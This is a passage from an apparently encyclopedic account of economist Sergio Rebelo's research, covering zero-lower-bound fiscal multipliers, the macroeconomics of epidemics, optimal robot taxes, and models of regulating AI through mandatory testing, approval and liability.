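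Christiano and colleagues replied that most of the spending in those experiments came after the central bank had started to adjust its rate again. Their own model gives the same result in that case. If purchases begin only after the period of zero rates, the multiplier in the simple model is 0.46, because people expect the central bank to offset them. If purchases are delayed by one quarter but begin while rates are still at zero, the multiplier is 1.5. In the larger model, the peak multiplier falls from 2.3 to 1.06 when half of the spending comes after the period of zero rates.

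The reply explains why the two papers disagree, but a government still has to guess how long rates will stay at zero. The Federal Reserve kept its rate near zero until December 2015, so most of the American stimulus was spent while rates were still near zero. But in the model, the effect of the spending also depends on what people expect future rates to be, and few people expected rates to stay near zero for seven years.

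Economists also can't easily check the multiplier against historical data. Governments spend more when output falls, which can hide the effect of that spending. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a government that adjusts its purchases to keep output exactly constant, in which case a simple regression would find a multiplier of zero.

They calculated that higher government purchases during the US recession added at most 0.7 percent to annual GDP, even with a multiplier of 2.3. Much of the stimulus went to households as transfers, while states and cities cut their purchases, so total government consumption rose by only about 2 percent.

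### Epidemics and the economy

In March 2020 Rebelo, Eichenbaum and the German macroeconomist Mathias Trabandt released a model of a different kind of recession. Standard epidemic models divide the population into susceptible, infected, recovered and dead, and assume that people behave the same way however dangerous the disease becomes. Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt (2020), in *The Macroeconomics of Epidemics*, let people respond. Each week the number of new infections is

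π₁(*SC*ˢ)(*IC*ⁱ) + π₂(*SN*ˢ)(*IN*ⁱ) + π₃*SI*

Here *S* and *I* are the shares of the population that are susceptible and infected. *C*ˢ and *C*ⁱ are how much a person in each group consumes, and *N*ˢ and *N*ⁱ are how many hours they work. The first term covers infections while shopping or eating out, the second infections at work, and the third infections from all other contacts. Using influenza studies and surveys of how Americans spend their time, the three economists assigned one sixth of early infections to consumption, one sixth to work and two thirds to other contacts.

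With these shares, reducing infections through economic restrictions requires large cuts in consumption and work. If everyone consumes and works half as much, the first two terms fall by three quarters, but total infections fall by only a quarter.

Susceptible people voluntarily cut back their activity because they fear infection. People who already have the disease gain nothing by staying home, and each person takes the overall infection rate as given. Their activity therefore has an external effect, a harm to people who did not choose it. The usual remedy in economics is a Pigouvian tax, set equal to the external harm an activity causes. The model represents lockdowns as a tax on everyone's consumption, with the proceeds returned in equal payments. Rebelo later used the concept of external effects in his work on AI.

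The table gives the main results for the United States. The benchmark version allows for overloaded hospitals and a possible vaccine or treatment, but its figures are for the bad case in which neither a vaccine nor a treatment arrives.

| Version | Average fall in consumption, first year | Peak share infected | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard epidemic model | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1 million |
| People respond to the risk | 4.7% | 5.2% | 890,000 |
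| Benchmark, no containment | 7% | 4.7% | about 1.3 million |
| Benchmark, best containment | 22% | 2.5% | about 860,000 |

Containment saves roughly half a million lives in the benchmark. The March 2020 draft, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *The macroeconomics of pandemics* (2020), estimated 0.6 million. Such a deep recession is worthwhile in the model largely because each life is valued at $9.3 million, which makes 460,000 lives worth about $4.3 trillion. The extra fall in consumption costs roughly $2.9 trillion in the first year, plus any later losses.

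Without the prospect of a vaccine, the government should tighten restrictions gradually as infections rise, because the epidemic ends only when enough people have become immune through infection. If a vaccine may arrive, the government should impose strict restrictions at once, because people who avoid infection now may never catch the disease. Lifting these restrictions after 12 weeks raises consumption by about 17 percent, but infections then surge and cause a second recession.

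The model was popular with central bankers early in the pandemic, according to *To Freeze or Not to Freeze?*, a later study that combined economic and epidemic models. *Closed for business* (2021), a study of business shutdowns, found evidence of the external effect in infections among people who had no part in the businesses' activities.

In April 2021 Eichenbaum and colleagues compared their model with events. US GDP was 3.6 percent lower in 2020 than in 2019, while output fell by 4.7 percent in the model without containment. The model implied between 500,000 and 1.5 million deaths without a successful vaccination campaign, and the US death toll passed one million in May 2022. But the model produced a second wave only if governments lifted restrictions too early, and that wave was much smaller than the actual one in the winter of 2020–21. They suspected that the mismatch arose because the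 model left out seasonal changes in transmission and shifts in how people reacted to the risk.

Another weakness is the assumption about how fast the virus spreads. In the baseline, one infected person in a fully susceptible population infects 1.45 others, which is at the low end of published estimates. The three chose this value partly because higher ones gave implausible results. With a value of 2.95, infections peak after 13 weeks, with almost a third of the population infected at once. The model also leaves out masks and the option of switching from restaurants to takeaway food, so people can slow the virus only by consuming and working less. It therefore probably overstates the output a country must give up to save a given number of lives.

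In the model, isolating only the infected does the least economic damage. If the government can identify them and deliver what they need, everyone else works and shops as usual, the outbreak dies out and there is almost no recession. This requires accurate tests on a very large scale, which no country had in March 2020. It also leaves most people without immunity, so officials would have to find and isolate every new case until the virus disappeared.

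## Taxing robots and regulating AI: the work with Guerreiro and Teles, 2017–2026

In February 2017 Bill Gates told the news site Quartz that a robot that takes a person's job should pay taxes. That August, Rebelo, João Guerreiro and Pedro Teles released the first draft of a paper on robot taxes. Guerreiro was then at Northwestern and is now at UCLA and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Teles works at the Bank of Portugal and the Católica-Lisbon School of Business & Economics.

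*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2017), by Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, begins with the novelist Kurt Vonnegut. While working in public relations at General Electric, Vonnegut saw a milling machine run by a punch-card computer outperform the company's best machinists. He then wrote *Player Piano*, in which children who pass a test become engineers and design robots, while those who fail have no jobs and live on government support. The economists ask whether real economies are heading that way and how governments should respond.

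Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that a robot tax can be justified because it can narrow the gap between high and low wages. Gates wanted the tax to replace revenue from the routine jobs that robots eliminate, but in the economists' model it isn't needed for that, because automation raises output and total tax revenue.

### How a robot tax can help low-paid workers

The model has two occupations, routine and non-routine. Robots can do the tasks of routine workers, and they make non-routine workers more productive. "Robot" means any production input with both effects, so it can include software.

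In the simplest version, robots and routine workers are equally good at every routine task. As long as firms use both, a routine worker must cost the same as a robot plus the tax on it. If workers cost more, firms would replace them all. A 5 percent robot tax therefore raises routine wages by 5 percent. It also lowers non-routine wages, because firms buy fewer robots for non-routine workers to work with. The drop is about 5 percent if non-routine workers' share of output is 48 percent, as in the paper's calibration. If the two groups earned $20 and $40 an hour before the tax, they earn $21 and about $38 afterward.

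In the model, as in James Mirrlees's 1971 theory of income taxation, the government sees what people earn but not their occupations, so it can't tax non-routine workers and pay routine workers directly. This limits how much it can give to low earners. A routine worker paid $20 an hour earns $800 in a 40-hour week, and a non-routine worker paid $40 an hour can earn that in 20 hours. If people with incomes of $800 receive large benefits, some non-routine workers will cut their hours to collect them. After the robot tax, the routine worker earns $840, and the non-routine worker needs about 22 hours to match it. Cutting hours becomes less attractive, so the government can give more to low earners before high earners start to work less.

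The tax lowers output because it leads firms to use people for some tasks that robots could do more cheaply. If hours of work don't change, a 5 percent tax reduces the part of net output that depends on non-routine work by about 0.3 percent, and a 10 percent tax by about 0.9 percent. A very small tax barely reduces output but already narrows the wage gap. The best tax is therefore above zero if the government wants to help routine workers and firms still employ some of them.

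This breaks a well-known rule, which Mirrlees and Peter Diamond established in 1971, that governments should not tax the inputs firms use in production, even when their other taxes are distorting. But the rule assumes that the government can tax each kind of work at its own rate, and an ordinary income tax treats two people with the same income alike. The rule would still hold if all workers were interchangeable, because a robot tax could not then change their relative wages. Economists had known since the 1990s that the rule can fail when workers are not interchangeable. Rebelo and his co-authors applied that exception to automation and asked how long it lasts.

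### Why the tax should end

In the full model, people choose an occupation before they start work, stay in it for 40 years and then retire. Some find it much harder than others to learn non-routine skills. People's preferences are consistent with balanced growth, like those Rebelo helped derive in 1988.

Older routine workers can no longer change occupation, so helping them doesn't affect anyone's training. Generous help for future routine workers, however, would give young people less reason to learn non-routine skills. The best policy therefore offers later generations of routine workers much less. Once it offers so little that no non-routine worker would want to imitate them, the robot tax no longer helps with redistribution and only makes production less efficient.

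Rebelo and colleagues calibrated the model to US wages and occupations from 1987 to 2017 and calculated the best plan starting in 2018. They also considered a scenario in which robot costs fall as fast as computer prices did between 1995 and 2015, more than ten times as fast as in the main calibration.

| | 2018–27 | 2028–37 | 2038–47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main calibration** | | | |
| Robot tax | 5.1% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
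| New workers choosing non-routine jobs | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Non-routine wage as a multiple of routine wage | 1.38 | 1.52 | 1.63 |
| **Fast progress** | | | |
| Robot tax | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| New workers choosing non-routine jobs | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Non-routine wage as a multiple of routine wage | 1.36 | 2.79 | 5.12 |

In the main calibration, the tax is zero from 2048. The United States already taxes robots a little, because it taxes income from equipment and software. The paper puts the effective rate at 3.8 percent before the 2017 tax reform and 1.8 percent after it. The plan therefore requires a tax above the existing rate for two decades and below it after that.

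With fast progress, the tax almost disappears after ten years, even though the wage gap becomes enormous. As robots get cheaper, discouraging their use wastes more output. It also becomes efficient for routine workers to work fewer hours, so raising their wage does less good.

The robot tax brings a small overall benefit, equivalent to a 0.21 percent rise in consumption compared with the best possible income tax alone. Older routine workers gain up to 2.2 percent, while older non-routine workers lose about as much.

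The plan also requires governments to keep a promise that they will later want to break. If it had started in 1988, the best tax would have been 9.1 percent in the first decade, 2.9 percent in the second, 0.7 percent in the third and zero from 2018. But a government making a new plan in 2018 would choose 5.1 percent, because there are again older routine workers who cannot retrain. Young people who expect this change have less reason to learn non-routine skills.

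### Earlier drafts and other estimates

The paper's conclusion changed before the *Review of Economic Studies* published it in 2022. An older abstract remains on the cover page of the December 2020 revision and on Rebelo's page at Kellogg. In that abstract, the government adds an equal payment for everyone to the existing US tax system, and a robot tax is worthwhile only while automation is partial. This might have justified the tax for as long as people did any routine work. In the newer abstract, inside the revision, the tax ends when the current routine workers retire.

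Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning of MIT studied the question with fewer assumptions about how the economy works and relied more on measured effects of robots on wages. They also found that a small tax of between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value was best, and that it may fall as automation advances. The agreement is encouraging because the methods differ, though the basic reason for the tax is the same in both papers.

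Ctirad Slavík and Hakki Yazici had reached a very different conclusion in 2014. In their model, which has no technical progress and does not let workers choose their skills, taxes on equipment should start high and rise over time. When Rebelo and his co-authors also fixed the number of workers in each occupation, the best robot tax was higher and approached zero only gradually. Their case for ending the tax by 2048 therefore depends heavily on young people being able to train for work that robots cannot do.

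AI makes that assumption less secure because it can now write software and draft legal documents, which economists usually count as non-routine work. Rebelo and colleagues limited their conclusions to technology that replaces routine workers and helps the others. If AI instead replaces well-paid workers and makes low-paid ones more productive, their reasoning implies that a tax on AI would protect high wages and widen the wage gap, so a subsidy might do more for low-paid workers.

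Which case applies may depend on how people use AI. Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), concluded that AI that can work on its own mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that can only assist mainly benefits the least knowledgeable. If AI replaces workers in both occupations, young people have no safe occupation to train for, and the retirement of today's routine workers is no longer an obvious time to end the tax. If AI replaces all routine workers, the robot tax in the 2022 paper is zero, because no routine wage is left to raise. Economists cannot use the model to work out how to share income once machines do nearly everything, since its robots earn no profits for anyone.

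### The 2023 proposal for regulating AI

The three economists then turned from wages to the harm that AI might do through fraud, false information, political polarization or financial instability. Most of this harm is an external effect, like the infections in Rebelo's epidemic model. Their 2023 paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that a developer chooses how far an algorithm departs from existing ones. In the model, a more novel algorithm is more useful, but its external effects are harder to predict. The developer can release it to everyone or start with beta testing, and even a tiny test fully reveals the external effects.

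In this model, official approval after a test kept harmful products off the market, but developers still built algorithms that were too novel because they gave little weight to harm to others. Making developers pay for all the harm they caused solved the problem as long as they could afford it. But companies have limited liability, and in the model they never pay more than their revenue, so they ignore part of the damage in the worst cases.

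Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommended combining mandatory beta testing with liability. Developers would then make nearly the right choices without needing permission to release a product. The main drawback is that testing delays products that were already safe to release, but this matters little if the test is short compared with the time people will use the product.

### Why taxes fail when developers are optimistic

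By March 2025 the recommendation had changed. In a rewritten paper with the same title, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) favored a limited test followed by official approval or withdrawal. They kept this policy in the May 2026 version (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026). In both versions, developers are more optimistic about risks than the rest of society. As evidence of real disagreement, the papers cite Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, and Yann LeCun, who considers such fears overblown.

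Suppose there are 100 households and an AI product is worth 10 to each user, after subtracting any harm to that user. Each user also harms every household and the developer. The parameter χ, which measures the developer's harm relative to a household's, is 1 here. The developer can charge each user 10, so it releases the product if it expects each user to cause it less than 10 in harm. For society, a release is worthwhile only if the expected harm per person from each user is below 10/101, or about 0.1, because the harm falls on all 100 households as well as the developer.

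Suppose society expects harm of 0.5 per person. Each user gains 10 and causes harm worth 50.5. A Pigouvian tax on the actual harm to households would stop a developer that agreed with this estimate from releasing the product, because its expected bill would be 50 per user. But a developer that expects harm of only 0.05 expects a bill of 5 and releases the product. With limited liability, it could not lose more than the 10 it earned from each user, even if society's estimate was right.

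The regulator could instead charge 50 per user in advance, based on its own estimate. That would prevent a full release, but the regulator may still want a small test, since good results would justify a release later. The number of testers that society wants is

testers = κ × (αΛ*N*/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ

*N* is the number of households and κ is the number of testers that guarantees a result. With fewer testers, the chance of a result is (testers/κ)^α. Λ is the expected gain from a later release divided by the expected net harm from one more tester now, each weighted by the importance of its period.

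If *N* is 100, κ is 50 and α is one half, the formula becomes 50Λ². A society that puts Λ at 0.4 wants 8 testers, which gives a 40 percent chance of a result. A developer who expects twice the gain from a later release wants 32, even if the tax already covers all the harm the regulator expects during the test. To correct for this with a higher tax, the regulator would need to know what the developer believes. Developers would have a reason to pretend to be more pessimistic than they are, because that would lower their tax. A single rate for everyone would leave some tests too large and others too small.

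A limit on the number of testers avoids this problem. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and so wants at least 8 testers. If the limit is 8, each chooses exactly 8. The regulator then looks at the results and either approves the product for everyone or withdraws it. Products with low expected harm are not tested.

The failure of taxes applies only to an ordinary tax that charges the same amount for each user. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could produce the same outcome as the limit if it confiscated the revenue of any developer who chose the wrong number of testers, although such a tax would in effect be a regulation.

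The paper also evaluates every outcome using society's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic and the developer is right, the policy keeps useful products from people. The later versions do not address the 2023 objection to approval, because they start with an algorithm that already exists, so the developer cannot make it too novel. A government that also wants to influence what companies build might still need liability.

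Testing first makes sense only if a release is reversible. If it is not, the regulator should, according to the 2026 version, allow or forbid the release at the start, depending on the expected benefits and harm. This rule may be the better guide for AI models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot recall the copies.

Economists disagree about how quickly to adopt AI, partly because they make different assumptions about how society learns about its risks. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that information about disasters arrives over time whether or not people use the technology, which is a reason to wait. Joshua Gans assumes that people learn about harm through use, which can justify faster adoption if it is reversible. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume learning through use, but in their model a limited test lets society learn while exposing fewer people to the risk.

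### Europe, the United States and Claude Mythos

Guerreiro and colleagues see the European Union's approach as closer to the policy they recommend. Its AI Act bans some uses of AI and provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under official supervision before full release. The match is loose because companies generally join these sandboxes voluntarily, while testing is compulsory for risky products in the model.

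The United States has relied more on lawsuits, consumer protection and enforcement after harm occurs. In the model, this approach works well if developers and regulators largely agree, developers know much more about the risks, and courts can make developers pay. It works badly if developers are too optimistic, cannot pay for the damage or cannot be linked to it.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a voluntarily restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. In the 2026 version of their paper, the three economists recalled that when they first presented the work, people often found it implausible that firms would limit a release to learn about risks to society. They described Glasswing as "precisely the form of endogenous beta testing" in their economic model, meaning testing that a developer chooses without a regulator's order.

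Learning about risks was only part of the purpose, however. Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). In June the company released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). The sequence resembles the two stages in the paper, but the company made both decisions itself. The episode is good evidence that developers sometimes test voluntarily, but much weaker evidence about whether they test on the scale that society would want.

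The economists acknowledge several practical problems with their policy. Large companies may influence regulators to serve their own interests (regulatory capture). High compliance costs could discourage innovation, and harm that crosses borders requires international cooperation.

Measurement may be the hardest problem, because the second stage depends on it. A regulator would have to put a value on effects such as political polarization and decide how much a particular algorithm contributed to them. Guerreiro and colleagues wrote in 2025 that testing and approval on a global scale would require large public investment in computing and expertise. They compared AI with electricity, which caused fires and electrocutions before governments introduced electrical codes, equipment certification and licenses for electricians. Electricity spread slowly enough for those rules to develop, but AI is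 spreading faster than governments can regulate it.
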